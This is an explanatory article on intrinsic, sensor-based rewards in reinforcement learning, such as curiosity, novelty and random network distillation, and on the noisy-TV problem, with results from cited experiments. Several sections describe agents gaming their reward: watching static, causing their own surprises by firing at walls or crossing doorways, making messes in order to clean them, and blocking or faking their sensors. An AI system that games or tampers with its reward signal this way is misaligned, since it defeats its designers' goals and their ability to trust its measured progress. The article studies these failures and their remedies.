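# When rewards are computed from the agent's own sensory stream

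## How a reward can be computed from what an agent senses

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to act so as to collect reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, such as a rise in a game score or a point for each cup a robot arm puts away. Often no such number exists, or it comes too rarely to learn from, so designers compute one from the agent's own sensor data. They may reward the agent for camera images that it failed to predict, that it has seldom met, or that look like a photograph of the finished job. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017), an agent playing the video game *Super Mario Bros.* received no score, only a reward for failed predictions, and still crossed a good part of the first level. But such a reward depends on what the sensors deliver,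 and an agent can change that without doing anything the designer would consider useful.

### States, observations and returns

An agent acts in steps, and at each step the world is in some state. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to the field, defines a state as a complete description of the world. The agent usually has only an observation, which is what its sensors deliver at that step and may leave a lot out. For example, a camera image of a kitchen is an observation that doesn't show the cups behind the cupboard door, though their positions are part of the state.

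The agent picks an action, the state changes (partly because of the action, partly on its own), and the next observation arrives together with a reward. The agent's policy is the rule that maps observations to actions. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights so that actions that led to reward become more likely.

Training aims at the return, meaning the reward added up over time. The usual version discounts later rewards:

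r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + γ³·r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. It makes early reward count more than late reward and keeps the sum finite when the agent runs forever. With γ at 0.99, a single reward of 1 that arrives after 350 steps adds only about 0.03 to the return, while a reward of 1 at every step forever adds 100.

The reward at each step can have two parts. Extrinsic reward is what the task itself supplies, such as the game score. Intrinsic reward is what the designer computes from the agent's own observations and models. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, write the total as

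r = r_extrinsic + β·r_intrinsic

where β is a weight that sets how much the second part counts. Some experiments drop the extrinsic part altogether. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, did so in 54 simulated environments, most of them Atari games, and used the game score only afterwards, to see how well the agents had played.

### Why designers use the sensors at all

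One reason is that task rewards can be very sparse. Pathak and colleagues also used a maze from the game *Doom*, with nine rooms joined by corridors. The agent gets a reward of 1 if it finds a vest and 0 otherwise. From the farthest room, the best route takes about 350 steps, and an attempt ends after 2,100 steps. An agent that starts by moving at random will almost never reach the vest, and until it does, every policy scores zero, so the task reward provides no signal for training. An intrinsic reward provides one in the meantime.

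Another reason is that outside a simulator, nobody can give the agent the true state. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) discusses a robot that cleans an office. Whether the office is clean is a fact about the state, but the robot sees only part of the office, and imperfectly. A designer might therefore reward it based on how many messes it sees. The paper points out that some function of the robot's actions and observations is always equivalent to the true goal. But that function tends to depend on long stretches of history in complicated ways, so designers settle for something simpler.

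Sometimes a goal is easy to show but hard to program. *Perceptual Reward Functions* (Edwards, Isbell and Takanishi, 2016) gives the example of a robot that folds origami. A picture of a finished crane is much easier to get than a set of variables that define a correct one, and the robot needs only a camera to compare its own work with the picture.

### The main signals

A reward based on prediction error requires a forward model, which learns to predict the next observation, or features of it, from the current observation and the action. The reward is the distance between the prediction and what the agent then senses. Pathak and colleagues use the squared distance between the predicted and actual features, multiplied by a constant. Burda and colleagues start from a more general form, −log p, where p is the probability the forward model assigned to the actual observation or its features. Squared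 distance is the special case in which the model's uncertainty is a bell curve of fixed width.

Novelty rewards depend on how often the agent has been somewhere. A common novelty bonus is 1/√n for the nth sighting of the same thing, so the first sighting earns 1 and the hundredth earns 0.1. *Integrating Novelty and Surprise for Experience Prioritization and Exploration* (2026) distinguishes novelty from *surprise*, which it uses to mean prediction error.

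A reward for pixel change requires no prediction. *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues, 2016) lays a grid over the image and rewards changes in the pixels of each cell, as a training exercise alongside the main task. Other rewards use optical flow, which describes movement by giving each pixel an arrow that shows how far it shifted between two frames. *Flow-based Intrinsic Curiosity Module* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2019) trains a network to estimate these arrows, uses them to rebuild each frame from the other, and rewards the agent for the error in the rebuilt frames. The agent is therefore rewarded for finding motion that the network has not yet mastered.

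Learning progress is the fall in a model's prediction error as it learns. Hou and colleagues compute it by subtracting the current error from the error expected before the model's last update. A similar method rewards the amount of learning, meaning any change in what the model has learned. The survey *Adapting Behaviour via Intrinsic Reward* (2019) warns that a careless version of this method would also reward the agent when its predictions get worse.

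An image-based task score also takes its input from a camera, but unlike all of these, it stands in for the extrinsic reward. Edwards and colleagues compute it as e^(−D), where D is the distance between features of the agent's image and features of a goal image. A perfect match scores 1, and a poor match scores close to 0.

### A coin and an unexplored room

Surprise has two sources. One is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness and remains however much experience the robot gets. Suppose a robot tosses a fair coin and its forward model has to predict the result, with heads as 1 and tails as 0. The best possible prediction is 0.5, so the squared error is 0.25 on every toss. The other source is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and shrinks with experience. When the robot first enters a room, its forward model predicts badly because it has no data about the room,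 but its predictions improve over repeated visits.

The same object can have both a property that can be learned and outcomes that stay random. If a coin may be bent, a robot can learn its bias, but the next toss is still random.

On a single step, a prediction error of a given size produces the same reward whether it comes from a coin flip or a new room. Hou and colleagues write the next observation as a predictable part plus noise unrelated to how the environment works. As training goes on, the forward model learns the predictable part, which then contributes less to the error, while the noise contributes as much as before. So an agent that is at first rewarded mostly for finding new rooms can end up being rewarded only for observing randomness, even though the reward formula hasn't changed.

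The noise an agent senses may already be there, like a television that someone left on. It may also be action-triggered, meaning that random observations appear when the agent takes a particular action, such as pressing a button on the remote.

### Three routes to unearned reward

The example here is an imaginary household robot with a camera, wheels and an arm. Its owner wants a tidy flat and presses a button that gives the robot a reward of 1 when the flat is tidy. This reward is rare, so the designer adds an intrinsic reward for prediction error, hoping the robot will learn about the rooms. Unless otherwise stated, what follows comes from the formulas and from published thought experiments.

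An agent that earns reward for errors in predicting pixels can end up seeking out noise. A robot with this reward would park in front of a television showing static. Pathak and colleagues make the same argument with tree leaves in a breeze. No model will predict where each leaf goes next, so the agent will keep watching the leaves indefinitely.

As a rough calculation, suppose the forward model's prediction error on the static is 0.25 per step, the same as on the coin, with β at 0.01 and γ at 0.99. Watching the television forever is then worth 0.01 × 0.25 × 100, or 0.25. If tidying takes 350 steps through rooms the robot already predicts well, the owner's button is worth 0.03, about an eighth as much. The designer could reverse the order by cutting β below about 0.0012, but the reward for exploring new rooms would shrink in the same proportion.

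The robot can also cause the change itself by repeatedly swinging its camera from side to side, flicking the light switch, or throwing a pile of papers in the air. How much reward this self-induced change produces depends on the signal. Under a pixel-change reward, flicking the switch produces reward every time. Under prediction error, it should stop producing reward fairly soon, since the forward model receives the action as an input and can learn that the switch turns the light off. Throwing the papers continues to produce prediction error because they never land the same way twice.

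Pathak and colleagues try to deal with the leaves by predicting only features that help identify which action the agent took. This should exclude things the agent neither controls nor is affected by, but it offers no obvious protection against the papers, which the robot does control. Burda and colleagues describe the general problem, which is that an agent that is itself the source of the randomness can reward itself without making progress. They test this in a simulated maze with a television that the agent controls.

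Agents can exploit task scores this way too. Amodei and colleagues note that a robot rewarded for each mess it cleans up may make messes in order to clean them.

Finally, the robot can alter the sensor or its view. Amodei and colleagues imagine a robot that is rewarded for not seeing any mess and closes its eyes. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), the robot knocks a towel on top of itself instead. Capping the reward would not help, because the robot only needs to block its view to get the ordinary maximum.

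A reward that works in one setting may fail this way in a slightly different one. Edwards and colleagues trained an agent on *Breakout*, a game about knocking bricks off the screen, using a plain black picture as the goal image. The agent learned to score close to the maximum. Hitting bricks was the only way within the game to bring the screen closer to black. A physical robot with the same goal image and a real camera could get a perfect match by covering the camera with a lens cap, though nobody ran that test.

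Which alteration increases the reward again depends on how the reward is computed. A robot rewarded for prediction error gains nothing by covering its camera with the towel, because darkness is perfectly predictable. It would get more reward by holding a flickering phone in front of the lens.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish input tampering from ordinary changes of view, such as when a robot turns its head. The reward function relies on some relationship between the observation and the features of the state that matter for the task, such as where the dirty cups are. The designer expects that relationship to vary within a certain range. Turning the head keeps it within that range, but input tampering pushes it outside, so the reward is no longer based on accurate information about the cups.

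The definition has to refer to the cups rather than to the state as a whole. If the robot puts a photograph of a clean kitchen in front of its camera, the camera still accurately records what is in front of it, but the image no longer depends on the actual kitchen. The same problem arises with Everitt and colleagues' hypothetical car, which finds a bug in its GPS receiver, appears to be at its destination and stops driving. The extreme case is the delusion box, a hypothetical device that lets an agent replace its observations with any it chooses.

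If the robot and its reward function share one camera, throwing a towel over it also blocks the robot's own view, and the robot may need to see to earn later reward. Everitt and colleagues observe that this disincentive to tampering disappears when the robot and the reward function have separate sensors. A robot scored by a ceiling camera, for example, could cover that camera with the towel and still see.

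### When there is no task

In pure exploration there is no extrinsic reward, so a robot that stares at static is not neglecting a task. Manipulation in this setting therefore has to mean that the agent collects reward without learning anything.

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) gives a small example where this can be proved. A machine has an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between two modes. In inspection mode, the machine immediately shows whether the alarm will ever ring, and then its display goes dark. In play mode, the display stays on and responds to button presses with digits and random colours, following a rule the agent already knows. The agent can hear the alarm in both modes, so it learns nothing from the display. If it skips inspection, it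 might wait any finite time without learning whether the alarm will ring, because an alarm that has been silent so far could still ring later.

Viteri and colleagues then worked out which policies maximise the reward. When the reward is the surprise of each observation, −log p, every optimal policy skips inspection, whatever the discount factor. With a novelty bonus of the 1/√n kind, every optimal policy skips it if the scoring runs for at least 64 steps. Both results are theorems about optimal policies, and no agent was trained to find those policies. In the surprise case, the forecaster knows the exact odds of every colour on the display, so it has no epistemic uncertainty about the display, but each colour still yields a reward.

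## The television in the maze: rewarding prediction error

Viteri and colleagues worked out in theory what a reward for surprise favours. Years earlier, Burda and colleagues had trained agents in their maze with a television, an experiment that researchers still cite and rebuild. The television had an earlier version, a screen full of white noise, which Pathak and colleagues take from a 2010 article by Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who had proposed rewarding prediction error in 1991.

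### The reward and four ways to encode an image

In most of Burda and colleagues' runs, the forward model doesn't predict the next image itself. A network, written φ, turns each image into a list of 512 numbers, its features, and the forward model predicts the features of the next image. The reward is

r = −log p(φ(x′) | x, a)

where x and x′ are the current and next observations, a is the action, and p is the forward model's probability for the features that arrived. If the model was certain of the outcome and right, p is 1 and the reward is 0. With natural logarithms, an outcome at even odds earns 0.69 and a one-in-a-hundred outcome earns 4.6. Achiam and Sastry (2017), in *Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had already used this quantity, called the surprisal, as a reward. For their experiments, Burda and colleagues used the squared-error form

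r = ‖f(x, a) − φ(x′)‖²

where f(x, a) is the forward model's single best guess at the features.

The reward therefore depends on what information φ keeps from the image. Burda and colleagues wanted features that are compact (few numbers, without irrelevant detail), sufficient (nothing important missing) and stable (the same image gives the same features throughout training). Stability matters because a reward that drifts is hard to learn from. None of the four encodings they compared is guaranteed to have all three properties.

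| Features | What φ does | Compact | Sufficient | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Leaves the image as it is | No | Yes | Yes |
| Random | Applies a network whose random weights never change | Maybe | Maybe | Yes |
| Autoencoder | Learns to compress images so that a second network can rebuild them | Yes | Yes | No |
| Inverse dynamics | Learns to identify the action from the images before and after it | Yes | Maybe | No |

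Predicting pixels worked badly in every environment. Whole images are hard to predict, and small irrelevant details can make up most of the error. Autoencoder features may still contain noise, and training with them was somewhat unstable, so Burda and colleagues did most of the later work with random features and inverse dynamics features. Random features at least give the forward model a fixed target. Inverse dynamics features can miss important things that the agent can't immediately control.

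### Playing without a score

The 54 environments were 48 Atari games, *Super Mario Bros.*, a version of *Pong* in which the agent plays both sides, two simulated robot tasks and two versions of the maze. In the games, Burda and colleagues withheld both the score and the signal that a game had ended, because that signal can reveal information about the score. In *Breakout*, for example, a reward of 1 for every step survived is enough to produce a high score.

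Agents with inverse dynamics features outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games, and agents with random features did so in 70%. An appendix gives slightly lower figures for most of the training period, 71% and 67%. Beating random play is a weak test, and some agents failed it. Burda and colleagues cite *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey* as examples of poor results. Still, nothing guaranteed that agents trained this way would learn to play at all.

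In *Breakout*, every brick the ball hits leaves a more complicated pattern, which is harder to predict. Losing the last life brings back the full wall, which the agent has seen many times and predicts well, so it earns more reward by staying alive. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the agent discovered 11 levels with 2,048 copies of the game running in parallel.

In *Pong*, the agent's reward diverged from its score. The rallies kept getting longer while the score levelled off, so the agent was maximising bounces rather than points. When the agent played both sides, the rallies eventually lasted so long that the emulator broke. It cycled through background colours at random and stopped responding to the agent's actions, and the policy then collapsed.

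Burda and colleagues suggest that prediction error works in many games because designers lay them out so that players meet new things as they progress. None of the games produced the attraction to noise that theory predicts, so the researchers built an environment to provoke it.

### What happened in the maze

The maze has nine rooms. The agent starts in the room farthest from the goal and can move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. Reaching the goal gives an extrinsic reward of 1. Unlike the game-playing agents, the maze agents could earn this reward in addition to the intrinsic one. Agents trained on the extrinsic reward alone never found the goal. Agents trained on both rewards typically learned to reach it every time.

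Burda and colleagues then added a television to the maze and an action that switches it to a random channel. The action triggers noise, since one picture doesn't help to predict the next.

The television drastically slowed learning with both inverse dynamics and random features, but if the experiment ran long enough, the agents sometimes learned to reach the goal consistently. Burda and colleagues don't say how often, and their curves normally average only three runs, so the experiment is good evidence of a long delay but weak evidence of how many agents recover.

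Not all the agents in the maze got permanently stuck at the television, though accounts of the noisy-TV problem often suggest that agents do. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) describes agents that "become stuck indefinitely" around a noisy television, and Hou and colleagues write that a naive agent gets stuck at the randomness and fails to explore.

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, also write that an agent "will get stuck forever", though about a different test. They trained a forward model on pairs of handwritten digits. Another 0 followed each 0, and a random digit from 2 to 9 followed each 1. Even at the end of training, the prediction error was higher after a 1. But the agent did not choose the first digit, so they inferred "forever" from the reward rather than observing an agent get stuck.

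In some experiments, the agent does stay. In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) built a 30-by-30 grid in which each cell showed the agent a pattern of 200 black or white pixels. The patterns were fixed in the learnable left half and changed at random on every visit in the noisy right half. The agent started just inside the noisy half and received only its prediction error as reward. The share of time it spent in the learnable half fell to zero within the first few thousand of 35,000 steps.

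Unlike the maze, this world is half noise and has no goal, and both differences probably matter. Burda and colleagues don't explain why some of their agents recovered, but the extrinsic reward is an obvious candidate. Once an agent has reached the goal a few times by chance, it has a reward that doesn't shrink as the maze becomes familiar.

### Why a perfect forward model still yields reward

Suppose that pressing the button produces channel i with true probability pᵢ, and that the forward model gives that channel probability qᵢ. The average reward per press is then

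−Σ pᵢ log qᵢ = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ + Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The first term on the right is the entropy of the outcome, which measures how random the television is and doesn't depend on the forward model. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative and is zero when the model is perfect. Training can reduce the second term, which reflects epistemic uncertainty, but not the first, which reflects aleatoric uncertainty. So even with a perfect model, the agent still receives an average reward equal to the entropy with each press.

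Achiam and Sastry wanted to reward only the divergence. Computing it requires the true probabilities, which are unknown, so one of their two rewards uses the whole sum instead. They foresaw that this reward would favour the noisiest parts of the environment once the model was perfect. They argued that this might not matter, because an intrinsic reward is mostly useful long before the model is perfect, and by then the agent may have found the extrinsic reward.

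The television is a problem for this argument because its entropy is part of the reward from the first press. The agent will prefer the television as soon as pressing the button is worth more than visiting the nearest unexplored place, even if the forward model is still far from perfect for the maze as a whole.

If a television has eight equally likely channels, the entropy is ln 8, or about 2.08 per press. At a discount factor of 0.99, pressing the button at every step forever is worth about 208. An unexplored 30-step corridor that yields 3 per step the first time through and nothing after that is worth at most 90, or about 78 with discounting.

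The corridor yields more per step, so the agent might do better to walk down it first and then return to the television. If the way back takes 30 steps and yields nothing, this plan is worth about 192, less than 208. The detour is worthwhile only if the agent can get back in 16 steps or fewer, or if there is more to discover beyond the corridor. The numbers are invented, but they show how a smaller reward that never runs out can be worth more than a larger, temporary one.

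The theorem about the alarm machine uses the same calculation. In Viteri and colleagues' version, inspecting the machine and playing with it both give an average surprise of 2 bits at the first step. After that, the display in play mode gives 1 bit every second step, and the dark display gives none. The alarm is at least as surprising to an agent that skipped inspection as to one that didn't. Play mode therefore gives at least as much surprise as inspection at every step, so the result holds for any discount factor.

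The entropy formula holds when the reward is surprisal. Burda and colleagues' agents received squared error instead, and the part of it that training cannot remove is the variance. A fully trained model predicts the average of the possible outcomes, and the remaining error is their average squared distance from it. The reward therefore depends on how different the channels look. Suppose there are two equally likely channels, each described by a single feature. If the feature is 0 on one channel and 1 on the other, the remaining error is 0.25 per press, the same as for the coin. If the values are 0 and 10, the error is 25, though the entropy is ln 2 in both cases.

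For a random pattern of 200 black or white pixels, coded as 0 and 1, the best guess is 0.5 for every pixel. Each pixel has a variance of 0.25, so the distance between that guess and any pattern is √(200 × 0.25), or about 7.07. In Bhaskara and Wang's grid, the trained forward model of the agent rewarded for prediction error was off by 7.11 on average in the half with fixed patterns, no better than guessing 0.5 throughout. With an agent that moved at random, the error was 2.35.

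An outcome doesn't have to be truly random to cause this. Burda and colleagues note that a poor learning algorithm, too simple a model or hidden information can have the same effect. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta give the example of a robot arm playing with a bunch of keys. The keys obey ordinary mechanics, but predicting where each one will end up is so difficult that the robot could keep playing with them and ignore everything else on the table. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), which introduced a curiosity reward without a forward model, also lists these causes of error and notes that prediction error is a useful guide to exploration only when it comes from a lack of data.

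### Inverse dynamics and the remote control

Pathak and colleagues designed their 2017 method, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), with noise in mind. They divided everything that can change an observation into things the agent controls, things it can't control but that affect it (such as a car driven by someone else), and things it can't control and that don't affect it (such as leaves moving in a breeze). They argued that good features should cover the first two groups and leave out the third.

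ICM learns φ without anyone sorting the world into these groups by hand. It trains φ together with an inverse model, which predicts the action from the features of two successive images. Leaves don't help predict the action, so φ need not represent them. A weakness is that φ may also leave out a car driven by someone else, which belongs to the second group but may reveal very little about the action.

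Pathak and colleagues tested the method in the *Doom* maze by starting the agent 270 steps from the goal and covering 40% of its view with white noise. With ICM, the agent still achieved a perfect score. A version that predicted pixels did much worse, although it had learned the same task without the noise. ICM's success was observed in agents trained under these conditions, but their actions could not affect the noise.

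A television with a remote control belongs to the first group, the things the agent controls, so the features are supposed to cover it. The training task also pushes φ to encode the channel. To recognise that the agent pressed the button, the inverse model needs to detect that the picture changed. Since φ encodes each image separately, the inverse model can detect the change only if different channels have different features. The forward model must then predict those features, and it can't, because the channel is random. By this reasoning, the same training task that makes ICM ignore the leaves should draw it to the television.

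The slowdown in Burda and colleagues' maze fits this prediction, since it affected inverse dynamics features as well as random ones. Deepak Pathak, the first author of the ICM paper, came to the same view. He, Gandhi and Gupta wrote in 2019 that these features cope with noisy observations but fail when the agent itself causes the noise. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) interprets the maze experiment the same way.

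Hou and colleagues measured a much larger effect in *Mountain Car*, a simple simulation of a car in a valley. They added an action that freezes the car and replaces the agent's observation with random numbers. They then divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 bins and counted how many the agent visited during training. An agent with inverse dynamics features visited 90.9% of the bins on average without the extra action and 12.8% with it, the steepest fall among the seven methods they compared. The test is harsh because the agent can't explore the valley while the noise is on.

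*Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018) also casts doubt on the hope that ICM can at least ignore noise beyond the agent's control. It put several kinds of television into a simulated 3D maze and averaged the scores over 30 runs. ICM agents scored 23.8 without a television, between 6.9 and 10.5 when an action changed the picture, and 7.6 when an action set off noise. They did hardly any better, at 7.7, with noise they couldn't affect.

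That last result is hard to reconcile with the perfect score in *Doom*. The reward may not be the only cause, because the policy takes the same noisy images as input. In these mazes, ICM did no better than an agent with no curiosity reward, which scored 11.6 with the uncontrollable noise and between 8.5 and 11.5 with the changing pictures.

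## Agents that cause their own surprises: switching rooms and tagging walls

In the mazes described so far, researchers tested the agent by putting a television in front of it. Two papers from 2018 describe agents that found other sources of surprise, which nobody had planned. One agent walked back and forth between two rooms of an Atari game, and the other kept firing a gadget at walls. Each paper also proposes a reward that works without a forward model.

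### Two rooms in *Montezuma's Revenge*

The first level of *Montezuma's Revenge* has 24 rooms with traps, locked doors and treasure. Even a perfect player has to take hundreds of steps between rewards. An agent that moves at random picks up the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million, so researchers use the game to test exploration methods.

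The game is largely deterministic. OpenAI's blog post about the work, *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards*, reports that the researchers expected a reward for prediction error to drive the agent into new rooms. They gave it that reward on top of the game score. By the end of training, the agent was moving back and forth between two rooms.

The randomness came from *sticky actions*, which the researchers used to stop agents from memorising a winning sequence of button presses. With a probability of 25%, the game repeated the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. As *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* explains, this makes it impossible to know whether one more step at the edge of a room will take the character across. The forward model therefore keeps making errors there, however long it trains.

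A simplified calculation suggests why the agent settled at a doorway. Suppose the character has just walked right into a new room and the agent presses left. The character goes back with probability 0.75 and continues right with probability 0.25. If D is the distance between the features of the two possible images, the forward model's squared error averages at least 0.75 × 0.25 × D², or about 0.19·D². In the middle of a room, the two images differ only in where the character stands, so D is small. At the doorway they show different rooms, so D is large, and the agent can cause this larger error by walking between the rooms.

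The researchers saw similar behaviour in two other Atari games, *Private Eye* and *Pitfall!*. In all three games they noticed it by watching trained agents rather than by testing for it.

### Random network distillation

The method that the researchers proposed, random network distillation (RND), still rewards prediction error but changes what the agent's model has to predict. It uses two networks. The target network, f, gets random weights at the start and never changes. It turns each observation into a list of numbers with no particular meaning. The predictor network, f̂, receives the same observation and learns to produce the same list. The reward is

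r = ‖f̂(x′) − f(x′)‖²

where x′ is the observation that arrived after the agent's action. The predictor trains only on observations that the agent has collected. In a room the agent has visited many times, the two lists nearly match and the reward is small. In a new room the predictor has had no practice, so the reward is large.

This would fail if the predictor learned to copy the target perfectly, because the error would then vanish even in rooms the agent had never entered. The researchers checked for this with images of handwritten digits. They trained a predictor on many zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit, then measured its error on new examples of that digit. The error was smaller when the predictor had trained on more examples, so it behaves somewhat like a visit count.

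The table sets out how the paper's four sources of prediction error affect each reward.

| Source of error | With a forward model | With RND |
|---|---|---|
| Too little data | Present in new places | Present in new places |
| Randomness | Present wherever the outcome is random | Absent, because the same observation always has the same target |
| Missing information or too simple a model | Present when the model can't work out what comes next | Absent, because the predictor receives the observation itself and is able to represent the target |
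| Training that misses the best solution | Possible | Possible |

Keeping the target fixed removes the prediction error caused by randomness. To remove the error caused by missing information or an overly simple model, the researchers gave the predictor the same architecture as the target, so some setting of its weights matches the target exactly.

In the doorway example, sticky actions still determine which room the character ends up in, but RND computes the reward from whichever image arrives, without having to predict the room in advance. After enough crossings, both rooms are familiar, so neither gives much reward.

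To compare the two rewards, the researchers built a second agent that differed only in its prediction problem. Its predictor was a forward model with random features. These are the average final scores:

| Game | RND | Forward-model error | No intrinsic reward | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 8,152 | 400 | 2,497 | 4,753 |
| *Private Eye* | 8,666 | 33 | 105 | 69,571 |
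| *Venture* | 1,859 | 1,712 | 0 | 1,188 |
| *Gravitar* | 3,906 | 3,371 | 3,426 | 3,351 |
| *Solaris* | 3,282 | 3,246 | 3,387 | 12,327 |
| *Pitfall!* | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the forward-model reward was worse than no intrinsic reward. But in *Venture*, it was almost as good as RND, while the agent without an intrinsic reward scored nothing. Prediction error can therefore be a good exploration reward in a game where the agent doesn't keep returning to a source of randomness.

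Agents that received only the RND reward, without the game score, consistently found more than half of the rooms in *Montezuma's Revenge*, and one found 21.

### Dancing with skulls

Once RND agents had collected all the points they could reliably get, they often kept interacting with dangerous objects, a behavior the paper calls "dancing with skulls". In *Montezuma's Revenge*, they jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges.

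The researchers suggest that such situations are hard to get into, so the agent has seen few of them and the predictor's error stays high. They didn't test this explanation. If it is right, the error comes from a lack of data rather than randomness, and the reward should shrink as the agent keeps dancing.

Seeking surprises may get an agent killed as well as waste its time. In *Beyond Surprise*, Le, Do and colleagues (2023) trained agents in a small grid world where they had to cross lava to reach a goal worth 1 point. Agents without an intrinsic reward averaged 0.78, while agents with RND averaged 0.25, although the RND results varied widely over five runs. Le and colleagues attribute the drop to places near the lava, which are hard to predict and where agents often die.

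### Tagging walls in a maze

The wall-tagging agent operated in DMLab, a simulator with 3D mazes. Of its nine standard actions, eight moved or turned it, and the ninth fired a science-fiction gadget that left a mark on the wall. The gadget did not help with the task, which was to find a goal as often as possible in two minutes. Each visit to the goal earned 10 points and sent the agent to a random new place in the maze.

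*Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* reports that agents trained with ICM, the curiosity method based on inverse dynamics features, learned to fire at the walls until they ran out of ammunition. The researchers stress that they hadn't looked for a set of actions that would break ICM. They used the same nine actions as earlier work on DMLab.

The marks on the wall needn't be random, unlike the room crossings in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Savinov and Lillicrap (2018), in *Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning*, explain that a good enough model could in theory predict the marks, but that this seems to take a deeper knowledge of physics than a standard agent has. The agent still gets its reward because its model is, in the RND paper's terms, too simple.

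The firing became more prominent when the researchers removed the goal and left only the intrinsic reward. They measured exploration by dividing the floor into squares and scoring each agent by how many it visited. ICM agents scored 72, compared with 191 for agents that had no reward and so had nothing to learn from. The ICM agents' coverage rose early in training, then fell.

Removing the firing action hardly helped. ICM agents then scored 87, while agents without any reward scored 217. In the videos, the ICM agents tended to get stuck near walls with varied textures. The researchers guess that moving changes an agent's view most when it is close to a wall, so each movement there produces a larger prediction error. If so, the agents had replaced one way of causing their own prediction errors with another, and a designer could hardly remove their ability to move.

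### Rewarding observations that are hard to reach

The remedy in *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* rewards an observation only if the agent would need more than a few steps to get there from anything it has already seen in the current episode, meaning the current attempt at the task. The method works as follows:

1. The agent first acts at random, and the researchers collect pairs of observations from its path. A pair at most five steps apart serves as an example of "close", and a pair much further apart as an example of "far".
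2. A comparison network trains on these pairs. For any two observations, it estimates the probability that they are close.
3. A memory buffer holds up to 200 observations from the current episode, each compressed into a list of numbers. It starts out empty in every episode.
4. At each step, the network compares the current observation with everything in the buffer. The 90th percentile of the resulting scores becomes the overall similarity, C. The highest score would be the natural choice, but the network's occasional mistakes would distort it too easily.
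5. The agent receives the reward b = α(β − C), where α sets the size of the reward and β sets the point at which it turns negative.
6. The observation enters the buffer only if b is above a threshold, which was zero in these experiments. If every observation went in, the current one would always be a single step from the last and would never earn a reward. When the buffer is full, a new entry replaces a random old one.

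The maze experiments used a β of 0.5, so an observation with a similarity of 0.1 earns 0.4·α, and one with a similarity of 0.9 earns −0.4·α. An agent that runs in circles loses reward from the second lap on, because it has seen everything before. Firing at a wall shouldn't earn anything either, because the agent needs only one step to produce the mark, however strange it looks.

The researchers also tried an online version, in which the comparison network keeps training on new data while the agent learns the task. The table shows average scores over 30 training runs. In the hard maze, the agent never starts in the same room as the goal.

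| Reward added to the task reward | Easy maze | Hard maze | Maze with doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 | 8.6 | 1.5 |
| ICM | 23.8 | 11.2 | 2.7 |
| Episodic curiosity | 26.2 | 24.7 | 8.5 |
| Episodic curiosity, online | 41.6 | 40.5 | 19.8 |
| True position | 56.7 | 54.3 | 29.4 |

The agent in the last row was rewarded for visiting new squares of the floor, based on its true coordinates. Other agents don't have these coordinates, so its scores serve as a reference.

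In the hard maze, an agent with episodic curiosity found the goal about two and a half times in two minutes, while ICM found it about once. The online version found it four times. In the easy maze, the basic version did no better than an agent with no intrinsic reward. Its advantage over ICM was clearest when the researchers removed the goal. Episodic curiosity then scored 475 for floor coverage, against ICM's 72. The method made training 1.84 times slower than using no intrinsic reward, mainly because of the comparisons with the buffer.

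### A television in the corner of the screen

The researchers also put episodic curiosity through the television tests in which ICM did badly. They filled the lower right quarter of the agent's view with a random image. In some versions, an extra action switched to a random picture from a set of 3, 10 or 30 animal photos. In others, the image was fresh noise, which changed either at every step or only when the agent took the extra action. The easy maze gave these scores:

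| Television | Episodic curiosity | Online version | True position |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.2 | 41.6 | 56.7 |
| 3 pictures | 19.8 | 24.3 | 37.7 |
| 10 pictures | 15.3 | 26.6 | 37.1 |
| 30 pictures | 13.1 | 18.5 | 37.4 |
| Noise at every step | 18.7 | 28.2 | 38.8 |
| Action-triggered noise | 14.8 | 18.9 | 39.3 |

With every kind of television, both versions of episodic curiosity still beat ICM and the agent without an intrinsic reward. Their scores fell a long way, but the reward was probably only part of the cause. The agent in the last column had a reward based on true position, which no television can change, and it also lost about a third of its score. The policy had to navigate with a quarter of its view covered, so some loss was likely under any reward.

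With noise at every step, the online version lost 32% of its score, the same share as the true-position agent. With action-triggered noise, it lost 55%, compared with 31% for the true-position agent. The reward therefore seems to cause extra losses mainly when the agent can operate the television, although the scores don't show how often it did. The gap was wider in the hard maze, where action-triggered noise cut the online version's score by 69% and the true-position agent's by 35%.

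### Few channels and fresh static

Savinov and Lillicrap explain that their agent loses interest in a television because, once it has watched every show, they are all in its memory, and seeing them again in a random order is not new. This explanation assumes a limited number of channels.

Suppose each press of a remote switches a television to one of 30 equally likely channels. If the reward is surprisal, a press always earns at least ln 30, or about 3.4, on average. If the reward is instead a novelty bonus of 1/√n, where n is the number of times the channel has appeared, the first sight of a channel earns 1. After 3,000 presses, each channel has appeared about 100 times, so a press earns about 0.1.

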